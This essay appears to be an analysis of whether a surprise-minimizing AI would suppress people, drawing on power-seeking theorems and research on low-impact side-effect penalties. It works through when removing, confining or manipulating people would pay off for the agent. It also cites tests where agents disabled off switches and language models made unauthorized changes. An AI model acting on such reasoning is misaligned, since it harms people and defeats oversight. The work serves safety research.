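The agents that stopped particles in TwoRoom needed only one step to do it, and the particles stayed stopped. Stopping a person, a pack of dogs or a rival machine would take longer and cause more surprise along the way. A strong surprise minimizer would have to compare that time and surprise with what it would face if it instead shielded itself from the disturbance, learned to predict it or put up with it.

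### Four responses over three horizons

In an invented example, a source of disturbance adds 2 bits of surprise per step. If the agent studies the source, surprise stays at 2 bits per step for the first ten steps, then falls to the 0.5 bits per step that the agent can't predict. If it builds a wall, surprise is 3 bits per step during the four steps of building and 0.1 bits per step afterwards. Removing the source adds 30 bits of surprise in total, and none after that. The table gives the total surprise over T steps.

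| Response | Total surprise in bits | T = 20 | T = 100 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it | 2T | 40 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Study it | 20 + 0.5(T − 10) | 25 | 65 | 515 |
| Wall it off | 12 + 0.1(T − 4) | 13.6 | 21.6 | 111.6 |
| Remove it | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Building the wall gives the least total surprise over 20 or 100 steps, and removing the source gives the least over 1,000. The act of removing the source produces 18 bits more surprise than building the wall, but the wall takes 180 steps to leak that much, so removal has the lower total after step 184. Removal has a lower total than studying the source after step 30. An agent with only six steps left would do best to leave the source alone.

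Over a short horizon, the best response is the one that causes the least surprise at the start, but over a long enough horizon it is the one with the lowest lasting rate of surprise, however much it causes at first. If the wall didn't leak at all, its total surprise would stay at 12 bits and removal would never become the better option.

These figures are for an agent whose objective depends only on what reaches its sensors. For an agent that minimizes latent visitation entropy over the whole world, neither the wall nor learning to predict the source reduces that entropy. Its remaining options are to leave the source alone or remove it, and removal becomes the better choice after only 15 steps.

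### Retaliation, replacement and risk

The example so far assumes that nothing else happens once the source is gone. Suppose instead that the source's allies then harass the agent, adding 0.2 bits of surprise per step. The wall is now better at every horizon, because removal causes more surprise both at the start and afterwards. If the allies retaliate only once, adding 100 bits, removal still becomes better than the wall, but only after step 1,184.

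Replacement has a similar effect to lasting retaliation. If another fox moves in every 100 steps and the agent removes each one, it incurs 30 bits of surprise each time, or 0.3 bits per step, which is three times what leaks through the wall. Removing foxes one at a time leads to less surprise than the wall in the long run only if new ones arrive less often than every 300 steps. The agent might give up on removal or look for a way to get rid of all the foxes in the area.

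Removal can also fail. If the attempt has a one-in-ten chance of starting a permanent feud that adds 2 bits of surprise per step, the expected lasting rate is 0.2 bits per step, and the wall is again the better choice at every horizon. A longer horizon doesn't make removal more attractive, because the feud would also last longer. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) describes a related effect in agents that can run out of resources. They can be risk-seeking when the horizon is short, but become risk-neutral or risk-averse as it grows.

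People may also respond before the agent acts. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) treats this as a game in which people either trust an AI or try to shut it down first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. Each side knows the other's incentives. If the AI would gain, or at least lose nothing, by fighting, the only equilibrium is conflict, and both sides suffer heavy losses. So people who worked out that removal would leave the agent better off after step 184 might not wait that long. The AI could foresee their attack, which would increase its incentive to fight.

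### Discounting

Many reinforcement learning agents have no fixed horizon. Their designers instead choose a discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that multiplies the weight of each successive step. One bit of surprise 100 steps away counts as 0.37 bits now with a factor of 0.99, and as 0.90 bits with a factor of 0.999.

If we count initial costs in full and discount all later ones, the wall costs a total of 21.6 bits with a discount factor of 0.99 and 111.6 with a factor of 0.999. Removal costs 30 in both cases, so the wall costs less with 0.99 and removal costs less with 0.999. These totals match the ones for 100 and 1,000 steps because a discount factor of γ gives the whole future about as much weight as 1/(1 − γ) undiscounted steps. The two options cost the same at a factor of about 0.9946. A designer could therefore turn an agent that builds walls into one that removes things with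 a seemingly small change to the discount factor used in training, provided that the trained agent plans as far ahead as that factor implies.

### Which sources an agent would suppress

These variations show that a surprise minimizer would not necessarily suppress every source of disturbance. It would have no reason to suppress a source that it can shut out completely, or one whose removal would cause lasting trouble greater than the disturbance that leaks through the wall.

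For the remaining sources, the choice depends heavily on the agent's horizon. If removing a source adds 18 bits more surprise than building a wall and causes no trouble afterwards, an agent with a horizon of 1,000 steps should remove the source only if the wall would leak more than about 0.018 bits per step. With a horizon of a million steps, the threshold falls to 0.000018 bits, so the agent should remove sources that an agent with a shorter horizon would hardly notice.

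Capability has less consistent effects. If greater skill halves the bits needed both to build a wall and to remove a source, removal makes up for its extra bits after only 90 steps. If it also makes the wall ten times tighter, that takes 900 steps. A capable agent may also put one wall around itself instead of one around each source. If a thousand sources each leak 0.1 bits per step through a single 12-bit wall, removing them all would take 30,000 bits and would become the better choice after about 304 steps.

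However, retaliation, which made removal never worthwhile in the example, is less of a threat to a more powerful agent. Such an agent may also be able to stop replacements from arriving. More sources therefore tend to become worth suppressing as the agent's capability or horizon grows, although better walls could slow this or even reverse it for a time.

### Regions and resources

When we know an agent's objective, we can compare its options directly, as above. Research on instrumental convergence mostly concerns what we can infer about an agent whose goal we don't know.

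*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gave one of the earliest formal models. Its universe consists of separate regions. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, and those actions may use up resources or produce more. Each region's final state receives a score, and the agent follows the plan with the highest total.

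The theorems concern what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch, a plan for one region that returns all the resources it uses and at some point yields extra. Solar panels are an example, because they eventually generate as much energy as went into making them. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens to a region and a cheap lunch is available there. If taking it doesn't interfere with the agent's best plan, at least one of its best plans includes taking resources from the region. If those resources would let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it otherwise could, all of its best plans include taking them.

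The third theorem extends this to an agent whose score does depend on the region. Let Δu be the largest difference that the region's state can make to the agent's score. If the extra resources would improve the score elsewhere by more than Δu, every best plan still includes taking them. For example, if ruining a valley could lower the agent's score by at most 5 points and the valley's minerals would add 8 points elsewhere, the agent mines the valley. If the minerals would add only 3, the theorem doesn't determine whether it does.

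Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a Bit Universe, in which each region is a string of bits. The agent wants as many ones as possible and gives some regions more weight than others. It can burn a bit, which permanently disorders the bit but yields a unit of energy, and it can spend a unit of energy to turn a zero into a one. If the agent gives a region no weight, and there are enough zeros to change elsewhere, it burns nearly every bit in that region. If it gives the region some weight, it burns some of the bits and turns nearly all the others into ones. In both cases, anyone living in the region who wanted a particular mixture of zeros and ones would not get it.

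A surprise minimizer whose objective covers the places where people live is like the agent that gives their region some weight. But its objective wouldn't penalize burnt bits in themselves, because a burnt bit never changes again.

But the model largely leaves out the costs that matter most in the invented example. Each action has a definite result, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model can handle other agents only if the main agent can predict the results of its actions in the regions those agents occupy. But a surprise minimizer can't fully predict people, including how they would respond if it tried to control them.

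In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad objects that the model gives no reason to expect a low weight on the human region. Designers choose the weights, and an agent that gave that region a high weight would tend to move resources into it. This objection doesn't help with a surprise minimizer, because giving more weight to how predictable the human region is would give the agent more reason to control it. To avoid that, designers would have to give weight to something else about people, such as how well their lives go.

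### When power is predictably useful

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) measure an agent's power by how well it could do, on average, if its goal were random and it acted optimally. Suppose each state carries a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state can expect an average of 1/2 per step, while one that can choose the better of two states and stay there can expect 2/3. The authors prove that in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. An agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future will also tend to avoid shutdown, because shutdown would leave it stuck in a single state.

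A surprise minimizer could be an exception to this result, because staying in a single unchanging state may satisfy its objective. If shutdown counts as such a state, the agent has no reason to avoid it. The theorem concerns most reward functions, so it doesn't show whether a surprise minimizer's is typical.

Turner and colleagues also conjecture that when the discount factor is close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. This fits the invented example, where greater patience makes removal more attractive. But they say they don't yet formally understand when or why agents that seek power would disempower others. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner adds that the discount factor can affect which action gains the most power. An impatient agent might collect power that is useful right away, while a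 patient one might build up power for later.

Tarsney drops many of the assumptions about states and rewards. He describes an agent's position by the lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does, and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the first position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent will almost certainly choose it.

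Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither condition holds. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what an agent with random goals would do, because different agents need different kinds of power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first position, because it can rule that one out. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/4 instead of 1/9.

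Absolute power avoids this problem because an agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty is in at least as good a position as any other, whatever it wants. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, so Tarsney expects it to tempt most agents unless their prospects are already very good or they would have to give up a lot to seek it. If future agents live in a complex world with many powerful actors, as people do today, the theory is much less useful for predicting how they will behave.

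Both of Tarsney's exceptions appear in the invented example. A wall that doesn't leak already gives the agent very good prospects, and lasting retaliation makes removal do the agent more harm than good. Near-absolute power would matter to a surprise minimizer mainly because it could make removal easy and retaliation impossible.

Survival and gaining information, two of the usual instrumental goals, also look different for a surprise minimizer. Tarsney argues that survival tends to increase an agent's power, since a living agent could get roughly the same results as a dead one by doing nothing. But if only the surprise the agent experiences counts, doing nothing is not equivalent to being dead, because an idle agent still experiences surprise. Tarsney also relies on the standard result that free information never leaves an agent worse off. For a surprise minimizer, information may never be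 free, because learning something new can be surprising.

Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. He suggests that power becomes at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't defer. People's ordinary unpredictability could be enough to bring them into conflict with a surprise minimizer.

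### Objections that apply only when the goal is unknown

Thorstad points out that arguments for catastrophe must show that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently and catastrophically if they succeeded. This is a stronger claim than that many agents would seek some power, and Thorstad argues that the leading defences don't establish it. For example, theorems about keeping options open or avoiding shutdown concern what an agent would do to protect itself. They don't show that protecting itself would lead the agent to disempower humanity.

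One of Thorstad's objections is to how Turner and colleagues count goals. They show that if we shuffle the values an agent gives to different states, most of the results favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that we learn little from this about a trained agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could swap the two numbers, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had those values. This objection doesn't apply to the argument about surprise minimizers, because that argument specifies the agent's goal and doesn't rely on counting. For the same reason, the theorems of Turner and colleagues aren't evidence for it.

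Thorstad also proposes replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states in which an agent does harmless things like counting sheep and can never leave. By Turner and colleagues' way of counting, most agents should choose Dreamland because it offers so many options. If that seems absurd, the counting argument for avoiding shutdown loses much of its force. A surprise minimizer would judge Dreamland by how predictable its states were, regardless of their number, and might choose to count sheep there forever if it expected nobody to disturb it.

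*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more basic difficulty: these arguments need an account of what it means to promote a goal. It considers accounts based on raising probabilities and accounts based on fit, and argues that neither kind supports the dangerous form of instrumental convergence. The problem is smaller for a surprise minimizer because its objective is a number. An action promotes its goal if it lowers the total surprise the agent expects.

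Some writers, including Hayashi and Takahashi, go further and treat control as part of an agent's goal. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* describes an objective that leads agents to seek predictable observations and controllable end states while keeping their options open. Objections to inferring a desire for power from an unknown goal don't apply to these agents. But an agent that wants to control its own end state doesn't necessarily want to control other people.

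### Objections that apply even when the goal is known

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. For a surprise minimizer, retaliation, the risk of a feud and the 30 bits for removal are drawbacks of the same kind. Gallow is sceptical of the reply that such drawbacks shrink as an agent becomes more intelligent, because what counts as a drawback depends on what the agent wants. We know that a surprise minimizer wants to avoid surprise, so we can at least ask whether intelligence would make removal less surprising.

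Gallow also studies an agent with random desires and finds that it has a slight bias towards actions that leave less to chance. In one example with three options, it chooses the one that leaves the least to chance about 38% of the time and the one that leaves the most to chance about 29%. A surprise minimizer has a much stronger bias because leaving less to chance is nearly its whole objective, so one might infer that it would want a world without people.

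Gallow doubts the same inference for his own agent. It isn't clear that a future without humanity would be more predictable. Even if it were, the result of trying to bring it about could depend sensitively on how people responded, which would be hard to predict. In the invented example, the first doubt is about the lasting rate of surprise after removal, and the second is about the initial surprise that removal causes. Both apply fully to a surprise minimizer. A longer horizon makes the first doubt more important and, unless people's response causes lasting disorder, makes the second less important.

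Gallow finds a bias towards choices that allow more choices later, but not one towards self-preservation. In his example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. If its desires are random, the agent is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, also notes that Gallow's analysis doesn't support a bias towards survival. Whether a surprise minimizer would resist shutdown depends on how its objective counts surprise after shutdown.

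In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, a surprise minimizer might be able to let someone reprogram it without being irrational. That would weaken one reason to control people who could reprogram it, but their comings and goings could still surprise it.

Another objection is that agents may want power, but not enough to destroy their rivals. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to nation-states, which seek power but don't necessarily destroy every competitor, perhaps because they give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. A pure surprise minimizer gives no weight to anyone's welfare, so this objection applies to it only if its designers add such a concern.

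The form of that concern matters more than its size. If the designers add a single penalty of 100 bits for removing a person, removal still becomes a better option than the wall after step 1,184. If the agent instead loses 0.2 bits for every step on which a person it removed would otherwise have been alive and free, removal never becomes the better option. A small lasting concern can therefore protect people from a patient agent better than a large one-time penalty. The concern would have to cover confinement and manipulation as well as killing, or the agent could confine or manipulate people instead.

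Thorstad's 2024 paper suggests several other fixes, including limits on how much utility an agent can gain and rules against certain acts. Some would work here. If the objective ignored surprise below 0.1 bits per step, the leaking wall would be as good as a perfect one, and the agent would have no reason to remove the source of the disturbance instead.

Thorstad also proposes that an agent estimate the probability that people would judge an act morally non-catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by that probability. This discourages catastrophic acts if utilities are positive, but a surprise minimizer's utilities are negative. Over 1,000 steps, removal has a utility of −30 and the wall −111.6. If the probability is 0.01 for removal and 1 for the wall, multiplying raises removal's score to −0.3 and makes it look even better. He also suggests telling the agent to ignore any act for which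 the probability falls below a set threshold. This would rule out removal whether utilities were positive or negative, as long as the agent estimated people's judgment accurately.

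## Why wanting a still world differs from wanting to have little impact

Berseth and colleagues suggest that rewarding an agent for keeping things familiar might improve safety. Designers often write task rewards that leave something out, and an added reward for low surprise might help by discouraging "any unusual behavior" that the designer probably didn't intend. For example, a cleaning robot that had only ever seen intact vases would lose reward if it broke one, even if nobody had thought to mention vases.

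Berseth and colleagues tried adding the surprise reward to ordinary tasks, mainly to speed up learning. The full reward was

task reward + α log p(s)

where α sets how much low surprise counts. A simulated humanoid fell less often while learning to walk with the added reward, and less often still when the researchers filled its record in advance with eight examples of walking. A fall is both surprising and unwanted, so the two parts of the reward agreed.

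Wanting a still world and wanting to have little impact can conflict when an unwanted act makes the world calmer. The surprise of a state depends on how familiar it is, regardless of how it came about. So a reward that discourages a robot from breaking a vase may also encourage the robot to lock up a cat that might break the vase.

### Two kinds of penalty

A low-impact objective penalizes an agent for the difference it makes to the world beyond its task. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) explain the hope that such an objective would be easier to give an AI than the full range of human values. They cite AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's challenge to make an AI that puts two strawberries, identical down to the cell, on a plate and does nothing else.

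Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write such objectives in the general form

task reward − β × d(s, s′)

Here s is the state the agent has reached, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and β sets how much the penalty counts. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the baseline is often what would have happened if the agent had taken no action, which is called the inaction baseline.

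Surprise fits the same form, because adding α log p(s) subtracts α times the surprise. But a surprise minimizer compares the world with its own expectations, while a low-impact agent compares it with a world in which it did nothing.

The woman who crosses the robot's yard adds 3 bits of surprise a day, and fencing her out adds 500 bits in total. We can measure impact as the number of days on which her walk differs from the one she would have taken if the robot had done nothing. The table gives the total surprise and impact over a year.

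| What happens | Surprise | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| The robot leaves her alone | 1,095 bits | 0 days |
| The robot fences her out | 500 bits | 365 days |
| The town closes the path and the robot does nothing | Almost none | 0 days |

The low-impact robot has no reason to build the fence, or to object if the town closes the path or later reopens it. The surprise minimizer would build the fence if the town did nothing. If the town had closed the path, the surprise minimizer would have a reason to prevent the reopening.

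The same contrast holds on a larger scale. If an agent drained a lake, it would incur a penalty relative to an inaction baseline for as long as the lake would otherwise have existed. A surprise minimizer would experience some surprise while the water ran out, but little afterward, because a dry lake bed hardly changes. If it could predict the results of its own plan, even the draining might not surprise it much. A busy market square surprises an agent all day, but an agent that does nothing there has no impact on it.

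In a room where nothing moves unless the agent moves it, doing nothing minimizes both surprise and impact. Tests in settings like this could therefore make a surprise minimizer look more cautious than it is.

### When an added reward leads to interference

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, offer a test for rewards that designers add to a task. They start from a baseline policy, which is a default course of action such as doing nothing, and assume that an agent should depart from it only to complete its task. To test an added reward r_aux, they remove the task reward and calculate what a policy π would earn from r_aux alone:

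W(π) = E[sum over k of γ^k r_aux(s_k)]

Here s_k is the state after k steps, γ is the discount factor and E is the average over possible outcomes. The added reward creates an interference incentive if some policy has a higher W than the baseline policy. The agent then has a reason to depart from the baseline even when it has no task.

If the added reward is log p(s), W is minus the total discounted surprise. A surprise reward therefore creates an interference incentive whenever some policy leads to less total surprise than the default. Such a policy exists in any unstable environment that the agent can calm without causing more surprise than it prevents. In the yard, ignoring discounting, W is −1,095 for a year of doing nothing and −500 for a year with the fence. In an empty maze, doing nothing already gives the least surprise, so there is no interference incentive.

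Berseth and colleagues measured entropy in nine games. In at least seven of them, the SMiRL agent ended up with clearly less entropy than random play produced, so those games contain an interference incentive if random play counts as the default.

An interference incentive isn't always a reason to suppress something. A robot that walks into a quiet shed also departs from the default, but this need not bother anyone. The definition also assumes that the agent has a task other than reducing surprise. If low surprise is its only objective, then reducing surprise is its task, and nothing it does for that purpose counts as interference under this definition. The comparison of W still shows whether the agent would gain by acting.

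### A person's meal under three objectives

Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that takes food away from a person who is about to eat it. Suppose the agent watches for ten minutes and the person, if left alone, will eat the food after five. The table counts only whether the food is still there, not any surprise the agent causes by interfering.

| What the agent does | Minutes unlike the start | Minutes unlike inaction | Latent visitation entropy |
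|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the person eat | 5 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Takes the food and keeps it | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Makes the person eat at once | 10 | 5 | 0 |

An agent that minimizes distance from the starting state takes food away from a person about to eat it, because eating it would change the world permanently. An agent that compares the world with what would have happened had it done nothing (an inaction baseline) leaves the person alone, since the food would have been eaten anyway. An agent that minimizes latent visitation entropy has a reason to interfere, but no preference between food that is always there and food that is always gone, because both are equally unchanging.

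If the agent counted only its prediction errors, it would have no reason to interfere with a meal the person ate at a known time. If the person decided on a whim whether to eat, with even odds, the decision would cause the agent 1 bit of surprise. The agent could avoid this surprise by taking the food away or by making sure the person ate it.

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues tested the two baselines in a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt moved a dish one square after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person ate the dish if it reached the end. The agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal square and could get there just as fast whether or not it took the dish off the belt. With the starting state as the baseline, agents removed the dish under two of the three distance measures. The third measure had no influence because the moving belt made the starting state impossible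 to restore, which kept the measure at its maximum whatever the agent did. With an inaction baseline, agents almost always left the dish alone under all three measures.

The same interference arose in a different way in the 2020 paper, where agents earned an extra reward for keeping future tasks possible, such as putting flowers in a vase. This discouraged them from breaking things, but it also gave them a reason to save the food from the person, because some future tasks might need it. In a simplified example with one old state and one new state, the agent gains by preventing the change unless tasks that need the new state are at least 1/(1 − γ) times as likely as tasks that need the old one, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, they must be at least 100 times as likely.

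Krakovna and colleagues then stopped counting future tasks that would have become impossible by default. In the sushi restaurant, this reduced interference from once per episode to never. In a version that used a neural network to estimate the reward, interference fell from 0.64 times per episode to 0.05. In the other test worlds, the agents avoided side effects as well as before. Krakovna and colleagues also proved that the corrected reward gives the agent no incentive to interfere in worlds without chance events.

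### How low-impact objectives can also hold the world still

Naiff and Goel reject the starting state as a baseline because of the "stagnation" it would bring. An agent with this baseline treats every change as its own responsibility, including changes other people make, so it may take precautions far beyond its task to stop them. Some researchers call this clinginess. In the yard, the agent would have a reason to keep the woman wherever she was when someone switched it on, whereas a surprise minimizer would accept any fixed place for her.

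Clinginess is hard to remove without creating a different problem. If a designer leaves people's reactions to the agent out of the penalty, the agent has no reason to control those reactions, but it can avoid penalties by persuading or pressuring people to do its damage for it. If the designer counts their reactions, the agent again has a reason to control them.

An inaction baseline can also lead a very capable agent to seek control. Suppose an agent's task is to paint cars. Its movements disturb the air slightly, and because weather is chaotic, storms months later will differ from those that would have occurred if it had done nothing. The agent could reduce the difference by building machines to control the weather. It could also alter its programmers' minds so that they behave as if it had never acted, or spread through space to keep distant places on their default course. Researchers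 call such motives stasis incentives.

Something similar could happen in the yard. If the robot's mower is noisy, the woman might change her route. A robot that knew this could reduce its impact by steering her back to the original one, but it would then be controlling her to cancel its own influence.

A low-impact agent keeps the world on the course it would have taken without the agent, and that course can include storms, quarrels and new inventions. A surprise minimizer would prefer a world with no storms. People might have little freedom under either agent, but the life the low-impact agent enforced would at least resemble the one they would have had.

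It isn't clear that a low-impact agent would build weather machines. The machines would themselves be a huge departure from the inaction baseline, so they would reduce the penalty only if the agent's measure counted them for less than the changes they prevented. A surprise minimizer has less reason to avoid building them, since they stop adding surprise once they become familiar.

### Choosing a baseline

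An inaction baseline can make an agent undo its own work, which researchers call offsetting. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase would break when it reached the end, and the agent earned 50 points for taking it off. Since the vase breaks if the agent does nothing, an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline at every later step. Several agents took the vase off the belt, collected their points and put it back. Some others, whose penalty counted only irreversible losses, left it off the belt.

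A surprise minimizer would probably do better here, because a vase standing on the floor stays as it is. The designer sometimes wants things to stay the same.

Turner and others proposed the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. It compares the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its last action. The agent incurs a penalty for each change only once, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by reversing it later. In the vase experiment, agents with this baseline didn't put the vase back.

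However, a stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would break whether or not the agent acted again, so the agent is not penalized. The usual fix is to compare two simulated futures, one after the action and one after inaction, with the agent doing nothing further in either. The agent is then penalized as soon as it drops the vase.

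The 2020 paper shows that this repair is incomplete. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. From then on, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door behind it. If the baseline were inaction from the beginning, the default outcome would be an intact vase, and the agent would close the door.

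Closing the door is also a form of offsetting, but a desirable one. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing from the beginning, and relying on the task reward to prevent undesirable offsetting. For example, the agent could earn reward for as long as the rescued vase is intact, instead of only when it takes the vase off the belt.

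Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also lead the agent to ignore harm that results from completing the task. Many tasks have no clear end. And an agent that keeps earning reward after it finishes has a reason to avoid shutdown. They suggest using a causal model to identify which effects follow from completing the task, so that the agent leaves those alone and can undo the rest.

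Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent compares whole plans over a limited period. The agent could then close a door it had just opened, but it would have no reason to reverse something it did years ago. They point out that, since then, people may have made decisions that depend on the change.

Inaction can also be a bad default. If an agent driving on a winding road stops steering, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a stepwise baseline would therefore not penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. They suggest "following the road" as a better default for driving, but it is hard to define a default that works for every task.

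### Choosing a measure of distance

Even with a good baseline, designers have to decide what counts as a large change. One simple measure is whether the agent could still get to the baseline state. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues objected that this gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, because neither change is reversible. They proposed relative reachability instead:

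d(s, s′) = (1/N) × sum over x of max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

N is the number of possible states, and R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from state s to state x. Without discounting or chance events, R is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. Suppose there are three vases, each either intact or permanently broken, so there are eight possible states. While all three are intact, the agent can reach all eight. After it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach four of them, so the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. After it breaks all three, it can no longer reach seven, so the penalty is 7/8, or 0.875.

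This measure would discourage killing the woman in the yard, but it might not discourage confining her. If the robot locks her up and keeps the key, it can still reach the states in which she is free. The penalty is then zero without discounting, and with discounting it would be small if unlocking the door took only a few steps.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and others proposed, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the penalty for taking action a in state s as

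sum over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, a₀)|

Q_i is the reward the agent could go on to get if it pursued goal i as well as possible, and a₀ is the baseline action, such as doing nothing. The designer divides this sum by a scaling factor and subtracts a multiple of the result from the task reward. Because the formula counts increases as well as decreases, it can penalize an agent for gaining power. A robot that locked up the woman could control where she was, so it would be penalized if some of its auxiliary goals concerned her location.

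Whether a penalty counts all differences or only losses can also determine whether an agent resists shutdown. In another of the 2018 tests, an agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. With an inaction baseline, agents with either measure disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses, but not when it counted all differences. This is probably because an agent can do more when it stays on than when it is switched off, and a penalty for losses ignores that gain. But counting gains can also discourage an agent from making improvements that people want.

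*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility and the future-task reward protect the agent's own options, not those of the people it affects. According to Naiff and Goel, an agent can also get around limits on its power by creating a second agent that it doesn't control, which can then gain the power instead.

Designers also have to decide which changes matter. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that realizes it has slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If it measured impact by how much matter moved, killing everyone would be trivial in comparison. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant whose AI is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The AI might choose a process that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen.

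### Inaction in a chaotic world

Chaos can make a low-impact agent useless as well as controlling. If every action changes the weather, every action may incur a large penalty, and the agent does best by doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues explain that reducing the weight of the penalty doesn't solve this. The agent may start to act, but its impact measure doesn't distinguish ordinary changes in the weather from a hurricane that it caused, so it may no longer avoid the hurricane. If the designer lowers the weight in steps, one step might take the agent straight from doing nothing to doing harm.

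The problem gets worse as agents become better at predicting the detailed effects of their actions. A weak agent can't predict that its actions will change next year's storms. Greater capability could therefore make a low-impact agent more passive, whereas it gives a surprise minimizer more ways to control its surroundings. Naiff and Goel suggest counting only predictable impacts, but which impacts count would then depend on how well the agent predicts.

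Lindner and colleagues favour Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities instead of particular courses of events. The agent would calculate how likely each outcome is given its actions and given the baseline, then incur a penalty for the distance between the two sets of probabilities. If an action changes which storms occur next year but not how likely storms are, the penalty is zero. Lindner and colleagues knew of no working version in 2021.

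If the robot leaves the woman alone, each route has a probability of one in eight with or without the robot, so the distance is zero and this proposal imposes no penalty. If the robot forces her to take a particular route every day, that route's probability rises from one in eight to 1, and by a common measure of distance the penalty is 3 bits a day. Forcing the route would reduce a surprise minimizer's surprise by the same amount.

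An example in the 2020 paper helps show a weakness of comparing probabilities. A person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. Krakovna and colleagues want the agent to leave the person alone in those cases and to avoid breaking the vase itself in the other 90%. But an agent could keep the person out and break the vase itself 10% of the time without changing the vase's chance of breaking. Krakovna and colleagues would prefer to compare the agent's effects with what would have happened on that occasion. They say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation, where researchers can replay the same chance events.

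### Impact measures in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the older baselines despite these problems. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline because it doesn't penalize the same action repeatedly or penalize doing nothing.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes low impact one of five objectives for an agent that accepts human correction. Low impact ranks below deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable and telling the truth, but above doing the task. The impact penalty is a form of attainable utility that treats the world as staying exactly as it is if the agent does nothing, so in effect the agent compares the next state with the present one.

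That works if only the agent changes things, but it could bring back clinginess in a world where others change things too. Suppose one of the auxiliary goals depends on whether the yard's gate is open, and the woman is about to close it. The robot would be penalized if it let her, so it would have a reason to hold the gate open. The higher-ranked objectives should limit the damage, because the robot has to wait for a person's approval before it acts.

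Impact measures are also difficult to apply outside small test worlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that existing measures work only in fairly simple settings such as grid worlds, because they require an agent to observe the state of its world. Overman and Bayati add that attainable utility requires designers to calculate the best possible result for every auxiliary goal. It also gives them no principled way to set the weight of the penalty and no guarantee about how often the agent will do something unwanted. They adapt the method to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from overseers, such as smaller models.

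Another approach is to compare what an agent does with what its user authorized. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had permitted, and a program checked every change the model made against that list. The models made at least one unauthorized change in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate ranged from 5.5% to 25.9% across models.

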